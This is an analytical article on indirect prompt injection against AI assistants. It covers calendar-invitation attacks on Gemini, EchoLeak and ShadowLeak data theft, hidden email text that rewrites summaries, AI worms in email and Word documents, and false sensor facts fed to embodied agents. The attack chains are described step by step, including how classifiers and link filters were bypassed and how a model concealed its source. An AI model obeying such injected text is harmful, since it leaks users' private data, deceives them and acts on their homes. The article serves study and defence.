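The two demonstrations of short-term poisoning needed no tools beyond the calendar. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. In the other, when the user thanked Gemini, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and included a link. The researchers argue that an attacker could use the same method for phishing, by linking to a fake login page instead. This is plausible, because people may trust a link from their assistant more than one in a text message, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone would enter a password.

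For memory poisoning, the study relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, who planted false information in the memory of Gemini's web app. In the tool-misuse case, the calendar agent deleted a random event from the researchers' schedule, and a similar title made it add events.

The app attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on Gemini's ability to open other apps there. In one attack, an invitation's title made Gemini open a Zoom link after the user said thanks, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. Gemini didn't need permission to use the camera, since Zoom already had it. The same attack worked through the subject of an email. In a simpler attack, Gemini opened a web page on the attacker's server, and the researchers estimated the phone's location from its IP address. The same request also started a file download.

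The researchers used two invitations to steal meeting titles. The first contained an instruction for Gemini to include a web address in its next answer about the calendar, with the names of the day's events appended to the address. The second contained an instruction to open that address when the user said thanks. Opening it sent six meeting titles to a website that logs whatever it receives. Neither invitation would have sent anything by itself, so a filter that checked each event separately would have examined only half of the attack at a time.

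An email subject line made Gemini build a web address containing the subject of an email from a particular sender, and then open that address. In the worm scenario, which the researchers didn't build, the attacker's server would also collect the victim's contacts and send them the same payload.

The study's abstract lists fourteen demonstrated scenarios, but according to the paper, phishing, disinformation and the worm were not demonstrated separately, which leaves eleven. The evidence for those eleven is videos recorded on the researchers' own accounts. A video shows that an invitation title worked at least once, but not how many attempts it took, and the study gives no success rates. The researchers tested Gemini in early 2025, with models that Google has since replaced, and Google says it has fixed these particular flaws.

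Even with a low success rate, the attack could do harm, because sending an invitation to another address takes almost no effort. If a title worked on 2% of recipients, an attacker who sent it to a thousand people would succeed with about twenty. But 2% would be a poor rate for a burglar interested in one particular flat. The study is mainly about such targeted attacks, so the missing success rates matter for judging how dangerous they are.

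The attacks in the study switched on a real boiler, though they affected only the researchers. Google's statement nevertheless calls the techniques "theoretical".

### How the study scores the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars, to rank the scenarios. They rated the impact and likelihood of each scenario, then looked up the combination in a matrix.

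A scenario's impact is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. This produces some odd results. The study rates an open window as "severe" for safety, because a burglar might climb in, and as "critical" for privacy, because someone might photograph the resident, so the window's overall impact is critical.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning an easier attack:

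$$L = \frac{q + x + w + k + t + u}{6}$$

Here $q$ is the equipment needed, $x$ the expertise, $w$ the window of opportunity, $k$ the knowledge of the target, $t$ the preparation time and $u$ the user's part in the attack. In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker needs a laptop (3) and the computer skills of someone with a bachelor's degree (2). They can attack at any time (3), must know an email address (2) and need less than a day to prepare (3). The user only has to ask a common question (2). Phishing gets a 0 for $u$ because the victim has to enter their details.

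| Case | $q$ | $x$ | $w$ | $k$ | $t$ | $u$ | Average | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most scenarios | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) |
| Phishing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.17 | Likely (1.8 to below 2.4) |
| With the proposed mitigations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.17 | Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) |

These values follow the study's text. Its summary table seems to give knowledge a 3, but by the study's definition an attack that requires the victim's email address gets a 2. With a 3, the first two averages would be 2.67 and 2.33, and the categories would stay the same.

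The formula measures how little an attacker needs, so "very likely" is a misleading label. None of the six factors covers how often the model follows the payload or whether the victim's calendar accepts the invitation. Averaging also lets easy factors offset a nearly impossible one. An attack that required knowing Gemini's internal implementation would score 0 for knowledge, but if it scored 3 on everything else, it would still average 2.5, the same as a plain invitation.

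The third row covers the case where Google has adopted a combination of safeguards, including isolation between agents, limits on chains of tool calls, simple checks of inputs and outputs, and user confirmation when outside data is involved. The assistant would also compare what it does with and without the outside data. Nassi and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs (the processors used to run AI models), detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. On these assumptions, the risk from attacks that open windows, stream video or steal emails falls from critical to medium.

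The lower scores are the researchers' judgement, as they didn't build an assistant with this combination of safeguards and try to break it. The result is also close to a boundary, since an average of 1.2 would count as "moderately likely". If an attacker needed less than a month to prepare instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33, and the risk of the window attack would be rated high. The lower scores are also doubtful because the study lists private contexts and the rule that only the orchestrator may start agents among the proposed safeguards, but describes both as already in place when the windows opened.

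The study's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Its text lists four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14, or 71%, are high or above. The summary table has two lines for video streaming, one for the calendar and one for email, and counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The 73% probably comes from this count, although the study doesn't explain it.

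The two percentage points matter less than what the study counts as high risk. Four of the ten risks, including switching on the lights, have only a moderate impact and are rated "high" because the attack is so easy. The study counts even a negligible effect on the victim's physical surroundings as a moderate safety impact, so switching on a lamp falls into the same risk category as tracking the victim's location. The individual ratings are more useful than the percentage because they at least distinguish switching on a lamp from the video call.

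### A new calendar entry as a leak

After the disclosure, Google added further defences, including more user confirmations and better detection of injected instructions. But in January 2026, the security company Miggo reported a new calendar attack that worked on Gemini. According to Dataconomy (2026), the attack got past a separate model that Google uses to detect malicious prompts.

Miggo put the payload in the event's description instead of its title. Android Authority reports that the payload stayed inactive until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question such as "Am I free on Saturday?" To answer, Gemini read the events for that day, including the malicious one. According to CyberInsider, the payload then made Gemini summarise all the meetings on a particular date, including private ones, and create a new event called "free" with the summary in its description. The user saw only a reply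 that the time slot was free.

This attack was simpler than the theft of meeting titles in the earlier study because it needed only one invitation, without a second agent or a web address under the attacker's control. It was tool misuse in Nassi and colleagues' terms, because the calendar tools both delivered the injected instructions and carried them out. Isolating the calendar from the smart home or the browser would not have stopped it.

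The wording was also less conspicuous than that of the 2025 titles, whose imitation markers and capital letters would look strange to anyone who read them. A user might well ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings or create an event. In Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Eliyahu, who wrote Miggo's report, contrasts this with conventional application security, which looks for telltale strings and patterns. A request to create a calendar event contains no such string, and whether it is malicious depends on who makes it.

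At first sight, the attack might seem to leak nothing, since the summary went from the user's calendar into the same calendar. But different people may be able to read different events there. Let $R(m)$ be the set of people who can read a private meeting $m$, and $R(e)$ the set who can read the new event $e$. Copying the contents of $m$ into $e$ leaks information whenever

$$R(e) \not\subseteq R(m)$$

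that is, whenever at least one person can read the new event but not the original meeting. For example, a manager may let her team see the details of her calendar but mark a meeting about redundancies as private. Gemini can read that meeting because it has her access. If it writes a summary into an ordinary new event, her team can read the summary. The private setting belongs to the original event's record and doesn't travel with the text.

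How many users were exposed depends on their settings. Eliyahu writes that the attacker could see the new event in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) refers only to some configurations. Dataconomy says the event's participants could see the text, which would include an attacker who was a guest. An outsider who is neither a guest nor able to see the calendar's details would get nothing. According to Google's help page on invitations, people who can see only when a user is free or busy can't read event details. The attack therefore suits a colleague better than a stranger, at least where colleagues share their calendars.

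The payload stayed inactive until the user asked Gemini about the schedule, so Eliyahu's claim that the attacker could read the data without any user action is true only if that question doesn't count as an action. As with the earlier study, the published accounts describe a working demonstration but give no success rate. They report no criminal use of the flaw. Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw, according to Security Boulevard.

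Calendar events could leak sensitive information even before assistants could write them. A beta feature for company Google accounts lets administrators check an event's title, location and description for sensitive content, then log the event, warn the user or block the save. These checks might catch a summary that contained a customer's bank details, but probably not one that only revealed who was meeting whom. When an assistant creates an event, it can in effect send a message to everyone who can read that event. If a developer requires confirmation for outgoing emails but lets the assistant write freely to a shared calendar, the assistant can still disclose information through the calendar without confirmation.

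## Email and message notifications as carriers of instructions

Most people need to receive email from strangers, so they can't refuse it the way Google Calendar lets them refuse strangers' invitations. An email also gives an attacker more room than an invitation does, and the payload can be a few lines in a body several pages long. Most emails use HTML, so the sender can hide text by making it white on a white background or setting its font size to zero. Attachments add whole documents, often written by someone other than the sender.

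An email that quotes a thread contains text from several authors. If Anna replies to a supplier and copies in the user, the supplier's text arrives under her company's domain, just as in a forwarded message. Windows Latest's *Sorry Outlook Classic holdouts* (2026) reported in July that Copilot in Outlook Classic, Microsoft's older mail program, would read entire threads to suggest next steps. Microsoft planned to turn this on by default for people with the right licence. The prompt would then include text from any outsider in the thread.

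The bigger difference from the calendar is in how the assistant finds items. A calendar tool returns the events for a given day, so an invitation for Tuesday doesn't turn up in an answer about Friday. Many assistants search email and documents by meaning instead, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A separate model converts each stored piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same with the user's question. The harness then compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $e$ of each piece, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

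$$\mathrm{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

The harness cuts a long email into pieces $e_1, \dots, e_k$. Some of the email enters the prompt if at least one piece scores above the cut-off $\tau$:

$$\max_{1 \le i \le k} \mathrm{sim}(q, e_i) \ge \tau$$

An extra piece can't lower this maximum, so an attacker improves the odds by covering many subjects in one email. A user who asks about parental leave may then get an answer based partly on a stranger's email, without having asked about email.

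### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used this kind of retrieval. They called it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answered questions from an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and outsiders had no access to it. They could, however, send the employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of what happened next:

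1. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. Its wording addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. The employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The email consisted of many sections, each with a heading on a common office subject and the same instructions below it, so one of them was likely to match. Copilot put that section into the prompt beside the company's own material.
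3. The model followed the instructions. It picked the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot's answer included an image at that address. The employee's browser requested the image in order to display it, and the attacker's server logged the request, including the secret.

Microsoft had two safeguards against the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but these included Microsoft Teams, where one service would fetch any address contained in a request, so Microsoft's own servers passed the secret to the attacker. The email also included an instruction never to mention it, and Copilot did not cite it as a source.

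The discoverers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states in its threat model that the employee did have to use Copilot. The attacker could take only what was in the context at that moment, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched for the question, so the sensitivity of the exposed data depended partly on what the employee had asked.

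Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

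### The link to remove

Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, attributes them to a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak fails if any one of the three is missing. Ravia sees the main problem in step 3 of the chain, where instructions from outside the organisation direct the model to the organisation's internal data.

The outgoing request is nevertheless the best step to block, because software can block it without interpreting anyone's email. The block has to cover both automatic requests and links that a user might click. Taking the Teams service off the approved list would have stopped the automatic leak, but Copilot could still have shown the employee a link to click. If neither the browser nor any service behind it could contact an outside address that the model had composed, and Copilot could not display such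 an address as a link, the secret would stay in the employee's chat window even if the model followed the attacker's instructions exactly.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that the company expects some injections to succeed and designs its systems partly to prevent them from doing harm. It prefers "deterministic" defences, which block a route every time, to those that only make an attack less likely. It lists images, clickable links and tool calls as routes for stealing data. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

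Some routes are hard to close. If an attacker can observe whether the assistant has called a particular tool, Microsoft points out, each call or omission can reveal one bit of information. A six-digit login code is one of a million possibilities, and since

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$$

twenty such observations would be enough to reveal it. That would be slow, but login codes have been stolen in more laborious ways.

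A deterministic rule also blocks only the routes its designers thought of. EchoLeak bypassed two deterministic safeguards meant to stop data from leaving, and researchers have kept finding other ways to get data out. BeyondMachines reports that hidden text in an Office document made Copilot leak recent emails through a diagram. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that this attack relied partly on a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed its answers and required the victim to click a prepared link.

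In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a hidden instruction in an email made the research agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it had found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a browser safeguard would not have stopped it, and the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software may have had no record of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports the discoverers' claim of 100% success in repeated controlled tests.

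Companies can also remove the malicious text. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that keeps mail from outside senders out of Copilot's answers. It checks the sender's domain and ignores the content. It would have excluded the EchoLeak email. In early 2025, Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have done so. The setting is off by default and was still a preview in August 2026, with general release planned for February 2027. It also excludes legitimate mail, so Copilot can no longer summarise a customer's complaint. It would presumably still let through Anna's reply with the supplier's text underneath.

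### What the reader sees and what the model reads

Blocking every route by which data can leave doesn't protect a user who acts on a false summary. Forcepoint, a security company, built a simulator called PromptSpy to illustrate how a person and an assistant can get different information from the same email. In *PromptSpy*, Kumar describes a series of agents that invent a sender, profile a recipient and write an invitation to a conference. The recipient sees only the invitation, but their assistant may also process text hidden in the HTML or in metadata, which can change its summary. Kumar calls the example a concept and reports no success rate.

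Forcepoint did measure it in a second experiment. For *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney sent two emails about an invoice to a test mailbox. They looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained hidden text with a different amount and date, and an instruction not to mention that text. Outlook displayed 537 characters of this email, and the summariser received 1,009.

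Gibney set the criteria in advance and had each email summarized ten times. With the hidden text, all ten summaries gave the false date and the false amount, which was more than five times the real one, and left out the real deadline. All ten summaries of the clean email were correct on these points. None of the summaries of the altered email indicated that it contained two versions of the facts.

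Ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. Even with independent runs, an attack that works only 74% of the time would succeed ten times in a row in about one series in twenty:

$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$$

These runs were hardly independent, because Gibney used the same email throughout and set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The summariser ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a two-sentence system prompt and no protection. The test shows that hidden text can completely control a summary, but commercial assistants with defences may resist it better.

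Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, used instructions in outside emails to make Outlook's Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. He also got it to report a nonexistent cyberattack on the organisation and to put internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker. A user who has to approve the reply can still stop the leak, provided they notice that two of its sentences came from a confidential file.

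STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-55145, with a medium score of 6.3. Microsoft's fix depends on the email's origin. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* advises administrators to turn on tagging for external senders, which lets Microsoft isolate the untrusted text before Copilot receives it. Organisations that leave tagging off don't get this protection.

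Gibney recommends passing the model only the text a person would see. That would have stopped the invoice email, but EchoLeak didn't depend on invisible text. Its instructions were phrased as a request to a colleague, and a human recipient might have found them odd but would not have recognised them as commands to a machine.

### Notifications read aloud

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up to the calendar study, examined what happens when a user asks Gemini's voice assistant for their notifications. On Android, the tool that reads them takes text from any app that can notify the user, including WhatsApp, Slack and ordinary text messages. SafeBreach expects people to use this feature mostly when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving, so they wouldn't see the text themselves.

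The simplest attack changed what Gemini read out. Gemini announced a message from the user's manager asking the user to upload research documents to a particular folder, although the manager had sent no such message. The attacker didn't need to know whom the victim trusted, because a payload could make Gemini take a real sender's name from the other notifications and attach the false message to it. Someone who would ignore a request from an unknown number might well follow one that appears to come from their manager.

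In other attacks, SafeBreach again used Gemini's tools to open windows, switch on a boiler and lights, and make the phone join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The researchers also achieved two lasting effects that they hadn't managed with calendar invitations. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and it scheduled a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The memory belongs to the user's account, so an attack through a phone could affect conversations on a laptop or smart speaker.

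Google strengthened its defences after the calendar study, and Gemini refused every time SafeBreach tried the earlier kind of delayed trigger. The researchers got past the new checks by making the conversation that Google's software examined differ from the one the user heard. A user could then say "yes" to a harmless question and unknowingly authorise something else. Voice makes this easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, and most people answer.

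SafeBreach published videos of the attacks but no success rates. It reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated them. SafeBreach published the study in June 2026. A better classifier catches more malicious messages, but strangers' notifications still enter the prompt if the classifier doesn't flag them.

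### From one user to the next

In 2024, researchers built Morris II, the first well-known email worm of the kind Greshake and colleagues had anticipated. They named it after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Its payload made an email assistant copy the payload into outgoing mail, and the recipient's assistant then read it and did the same. The researchers ran Morris II in a test environment.

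In July 2026, Måløy reported a similar worm in Microsoft Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a post on his blog En Klype Salt. An employee downloads a market analysis that contains instructions in invisible text and uses it as a source for a financial report. Copilot alters figures in the report, and in the demonstration it halved them. It also copies the invisible instructions into the report, so when a colleague later bases another report on this one, the same thing happens without the original file.

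The worm needs people's help at every step. Copilot has to read the infected file while drafting or editing, either because the user attached it or because Copilot found it in the user's OneDrive storage. IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word* adds that the file can't send itself or open a network connection. Somebody has to share the new document, and somebody else has to draft from it with Copilot. A simple model of the spread is

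$$R = n\,p$$

where $n$ is the average number of new documents that people draft with Copilot from one infected document, and $p$ is the chance that a new document receives a working copy of the payload. The number of infected documents grows if $R$ is greater than 1. With four new documents from each infected one, $p$ would have to exceed 25%. Måløy's demonstration establishes that $p$ is above zero, but he doesn't estimate either quantity. A one-off memo might have an $n$ of zero, while a quarterly report that everyone uses as a template could have a high one.

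Microsoft confirmed Måløy's report within a month and twice tried to fix the problem. In April, it introduced a new editing mode that blocked his original wording, but he got past it with different wording within days. On 14 July, it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the worm with the even newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, but withheld the exact payload because the attack still worked. Telepolis.pl's *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reported that another fix was in preparation.

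Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted and to review both the sources and Copilot's output. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since even a careful reader won't see white text on a white page. Måløy also doubts that detection can solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge it, and by then the text may have influenced the model. He argues that a separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

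This objection doesn't apply to a rule based only on a text's origin, such as the setting that excludes outside email. But the worm still gets past simple rules of that kind because, although the first infected document comes from outside, the second is an internal report by a trusted colleague. To recognise the danger, the software would have to detect that part of the colleague's report came from the market analysis. Måløy suggests that generated documents should include a record of their sources and of the model's changes. According to Telepolis.pl, this would help to trace an infection but not prevent one.

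A payload can also persist in a single user's assistant. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which a finance chief has Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft's office suite, summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning. The attack plants instructions in one of the agent's skill files, so deleting the newsletter afterwards would not remove them.

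### Attacks in real use

Researchers discovered the flaws in Microsoft's products, and there is no publicly known criminal use of EchoLeak or CVE-2026-55145. For EchoLeak, this is fairly good evidence that none occurred, because the requests passed through Microsoft's systems and Microsoft told the discoverers that no customers had been affected. A lack of reports from victims would be much weaker evidence, since an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

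Criminals do send such emails. Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum about recent attacks that exploit the fact that an email can contain both an HTML version and a plain-text version, which are supposed to say the same thing. In these attacks, the mail program displays harmless HTML, while the plain text contains an injection for any AI system that reads it, so the sender doesn't need to hide the injection with white letters or tiny fonts. Rapp says that an AI system could "possibly" act on the text, so his account is evidence of attempts but doesn't show how many succeed.

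Reports of attacks through web pages are more detailed. Forcepoint found ten payloads on live sites in April 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. Some were meant to make agents delete files, reveal a secret access key or send $5,000 through PayPal. Proofpoint and Forcepoint sell protection against such attacks and have a commercial reason to publicise them, but the payloads are specific enough to show that somebody was trying to steal money this way. An assistant that opens web pages while handling a user's email could encounter them too.

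## Smart-home states, weather feeds and speech in the room

In the calendar study, the attack targeted the home, using an invitation to make the assistant open the windows and switch on the boiler. A home also gives the assistant input through device names, sensor readings and microphones, which pick up any speech nearby, including speech from a television. An attacker who can influence one of these inputs doesn't need the user's email address.

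### Names, titles and alert texts

Home Assistant puts the names of exposed devices into the system prompt. Security flaws unrelated to language models are good evidence that someone other than the owner can write such names.

In March 2026, Home Assistant disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-33044) in the dashboard card that shows devices on a map. According to MITRE's *Home Assistant has stored XSS in Map-card through malicious device name* (2026), a person with a login could give a device a name that contained a script. When somebody else hovered over a point on the map, their browser ran the script. The flaw dated back to a version from February 2020 and had a severity score of 7.3 out of 10.

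The attacker in this case would be a housemate or a guest with an account. Home Assistant's *Security* page explains that the project trusts every logged-in user as much as the owner. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-62172, went further. It affected names in the energy dashboard, and NIST's *CVE-2025-62172 Detail* points out that an energy company could supply a malicious default name, so the attacker might not need a login at all. (NIST mentions the supplier Tibber, but only as an example of a company that provides such names.)

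Software can fix flaws like these completely, because a script in a web page depends on special characters. If the dashboard converts those characters before displaying a name, the browser shows the script as text instead of running it. The same conversion doesn't protect a model, because a name containing a request for more heating is an ordinary sentence with no special characters to convert, so it reaches the model unchanged.

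A media title could reach thousands of homes at once, but few will have an automation that passes titles to a model, and the publisher doesn't know which devices those homes have. Alert texts are harder to abuse because the attacker has to get into the agency's or the weather service's system.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on an assistant through the contents of a weather feed, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. But researchers have attacked the software around the feed. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) includes a test in which the attacker tries to get the chat history by putting a payload in the description of a weather tool that the user has connected. Because the payload is in the description, the forecast itself can be accurate.

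*CONTRA* (2026) describes four attacks on an agent's weather skill through the agent's configuration. The most serious added a recurring task to search the raw forecast for signs of extreme weather and warn the user, which led the agent to issue alarming warnings with no basis. *CONTRA* partly attributes this to the skill's input, which is loose text from a weather website rather than validated data. The instruction to look for danger in ambiguous text was enough to produce false warnings, even though no one had falsified the weather data.

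A company that can write text into a home may also prefer that the assistant recommend a purchase over a free option such as opening a window. In further tests, Wang and colleagues compared instructions that sellers used to steer proactive agents towards their products. GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user. In the environment with the largest effect, 11.8% of simulated users chose the product after neutral text. An instruction to keep the product in focus raised this to 43.8%, and a further instruction to connect it with what the agent knew about the user raised it to 79.9%. Replacing the personal connection with offers of follow-up help lowered it to 34.0%.

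Wang and colleagues then showed simulated users altered versions of 43 earlier proposals. The users accepted 90.7% of the proposals that correctly matched the product to their needs, and rejected every one that described a configuration they didn't need, even after the researchers made it longer. In a separate test with conversations of up to five exchanges, full approval of the provider's goal rose from 2 to 6 of 25 cases.

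A home assistant has plenty of the personal knowledge that made the attack work, although this test did not involve a smart home. An energy company could attach a general instruction to its tariff, and the assistant might then recommend the tariff because the family heats the bathroom at six every morning. The company could gain the customer without ever seeing that information.

### Commands and false facts in the same field

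Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, compared injected commands with false facts on embodied agents, which are models that control a robot or a simulated body. Before planning, such a model receives a text description of its surroundings:

$$S_t = \langle O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t \rangle$$

Here $O_t$ contains the objects and their attributes, $R_t$ their relations (such as what is on the table), $Q_t$ what the agent can do with them and at which stage of the task, and $F_t$ the results of earlier actions. The attack changes a few of these entries but not the user's request, the model or the robot. The false entries contain no commands, but each fits its field and makes the attacker's goal look like the sensible way to do the user's task. In one test, the agent picked up a tomato when the user had asked for bread.

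For comparison, Liu and colleagues put the same goals into the description as commands. They tested three models in three simulated environments. The table gives the results for the indoor environment, AI2-THOR.

| Model | Command entered the plan | Command carried out | False facts entered the plan | False facts carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 48.1% |
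| GPT-5.6-luna | 6.7% | 6.7% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.8% | 4.9% | 100% | 50.5% |

Two of the three models ignored nearly all the commands but still accepted many of the false facts, so making a model better at rejecting instructions in data would probably do little against false facts. The contrast was weaker in the other two environments, where commands got into 29% to 87% of plans. Averaged over all three environments, false facts got into 99.1% of DeepSeek's plans and succeeded in 45.8% of cases, compared with 80.5% and 34.6% for commands.

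These percentages cover only tasks that the agent completed without an attack, which was about 70% of those in AI2-THOR. (The 89.32% in the paper's abstract is the largest lead over a competing attack, in percentage points, not a success rate.) Many of the attacker's plans failed because the agent couldn't reach an object or a step was impossible. Switching on a heater involves no reaching or gripping, so the figures for plans may be the better guide for a smart home.

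The attack depended on matching each false statement to the right kind of field and making the false entries agree with one another. Its success rate at the planning stage in AI2-THOR fell from 100% to 12.5% when the researchers dropped the first condition, and to 37.5% when they dropped the second. An attacker who controls only one sensor out of five may therefore succeed much less often than the full attack did.

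Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can change the entries, without specifying how, and measure what happens next. They also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot, which left its route and walked towards a computer, but they had typed the description of the room by hand.

### What can catch a false number

A filter for injected instructions looks at the content of an item. Suppose a thermometer sends "35", either because the room is hot or because somebody has tampered with it. If $x_{\text{true}}$ and $x_{\text{false}}$ are the two messages and $f$ is the filter, then

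$$x_{\text{true}} = x_{\text{false}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_{\text{true}}) = f(x_{\text{false}})$$

The filter has to pass both or block both, however capable its model is. The harness needs information from outside the message to tell them apart.

Until version 2026.5.3, Home Assistant's Android app accepted forged location data. NIST's *CVE-2026-54318 Detail* (2026) explains that any other app on the phone, even one with no permissions, could send it a false location, which it passed on to the user's home as the phone's real position. If the household had set the door to unlock or the alarm to switch off when the user came home, a malicious app could trigger those actions while the user was away. The forged coordinates were valid, but the app accepted them from any sender. In July 2026, Home Assistant disclosed related flaws in its Android and iOS apps, which forwarded scans of NFC and QR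 tags without asking the user and so let untrusted software start automations.

All of these attacks can work without a language model, since a fixed automation will also unlock the door. A model adds to the risk because it can use a value for a purpose that nobody set up in advance. Even a household that knows every automation that depends on its location sensor can't list everything an assistant might conclude from the sensor's readings.

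Suppose a user has told his assistant to heat the flat in advance if a hard frost is coming, and to lower the shutters if gusts will exceed 80 km/h. The real forecast for tonight is 6 degrees and a light breeze, but someone who controls the feed changes it to −12 degrees and gusts of 95 km/h. The assistant turns up the heating and lowers the shutters, following only the user's own instructions. Hiding a real storm could be worse, because the shutters would stay up.

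The harness could start by checking ranges. A rule that temperatures must lie between −50 and 50 would catch a broken sensor that sends 999, but not a false forecast of −12. A narrower range for October would catch that forecast, but would also reject the forecast of a real cold snap, when the user most needs the heating.

A program also has to enforce the permitted range for a reading. The sample prompt in the study of slimmed-down models by Zhang and colleagues lists a lamp's brightness as 65 and the permitted range as 0 to 100, but that range is only text telling the model what the lamp accepts. Unless a program enforced it, a reading of 400 would get through. A false reading of 40 would get through either way, because it is within the range.

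A second source is more useful. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two forecasts of tonight's temperature, the harness can refuse to act on them when

$$|f_1 - f_2| > d$$

With a tolerance $d$ of 5 degrees, the false forecast of −12 would fail the check against a second service's forecast of 6. The user's outdoor thermometer would be a weaker check, because it measures the temperature now and the forecast is for tonight. The two sources also have to be independent, because two weather apps that get their data from the same agency will agree even when both are wrong.

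In principle, an attacker could falsify the data before any service publishes a forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that changing 0.1% of the measurements was enough to make an AI weather model predict extreme events that weren't coming. An attacker would have many places to tamper with the measurements, because they come from many organisations' ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. A burglar is unlikely to do this just to control one home's shutters. But if someone did it for a bigger reason, every home that relied on the forecast would get false values from an honest weather service with a valid certificate.

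Limits on the action work even when nobody can tell whether the value is true. In the example, the harness might let a forecast on its own run a 9-kilowatt heater for at most two hours:

$$E_{\max} = 9\ \text{kW} \times 2\ \text{h} = 18\ \text{kWh}$$

Ten hours of heating would use 90 kWh. The two-hour limit may not allow enough heating on a very cold night. A time limit also doesn't protect a lock, because a burglar needs the door open for only a few seconds. A better rule for a lock is that no single reading may open it.

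A limit can apply to a result, such as room temperature, as well as to a device. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), which uses a language model to imitate residents while testing smart homes for faults, includes a rule that the temperature must stay within a set range when people are at home or asleep. This would stop the assistant from overheating an occupied flat, whatever the forecast. But the rule depends on whether the system detects that anyone is there, so an attacker who could forge the residents' locations, as the Android flaw allowed, might be able to switch it off first.

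### How well models notice that something is wrong

A model that knows something about how homes work might notice that the heating and the air conditioning are both on. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Some samples are snapshots of 62 devices, and others are sequences of changes over time with a short description of the household. The researchers created the anomalies by editing normal samples, so that, for example, a door is unlocked while the user is away, or a humidifier runs while the humidity keeps falling.

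They scored the models mainly by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of anomalies that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

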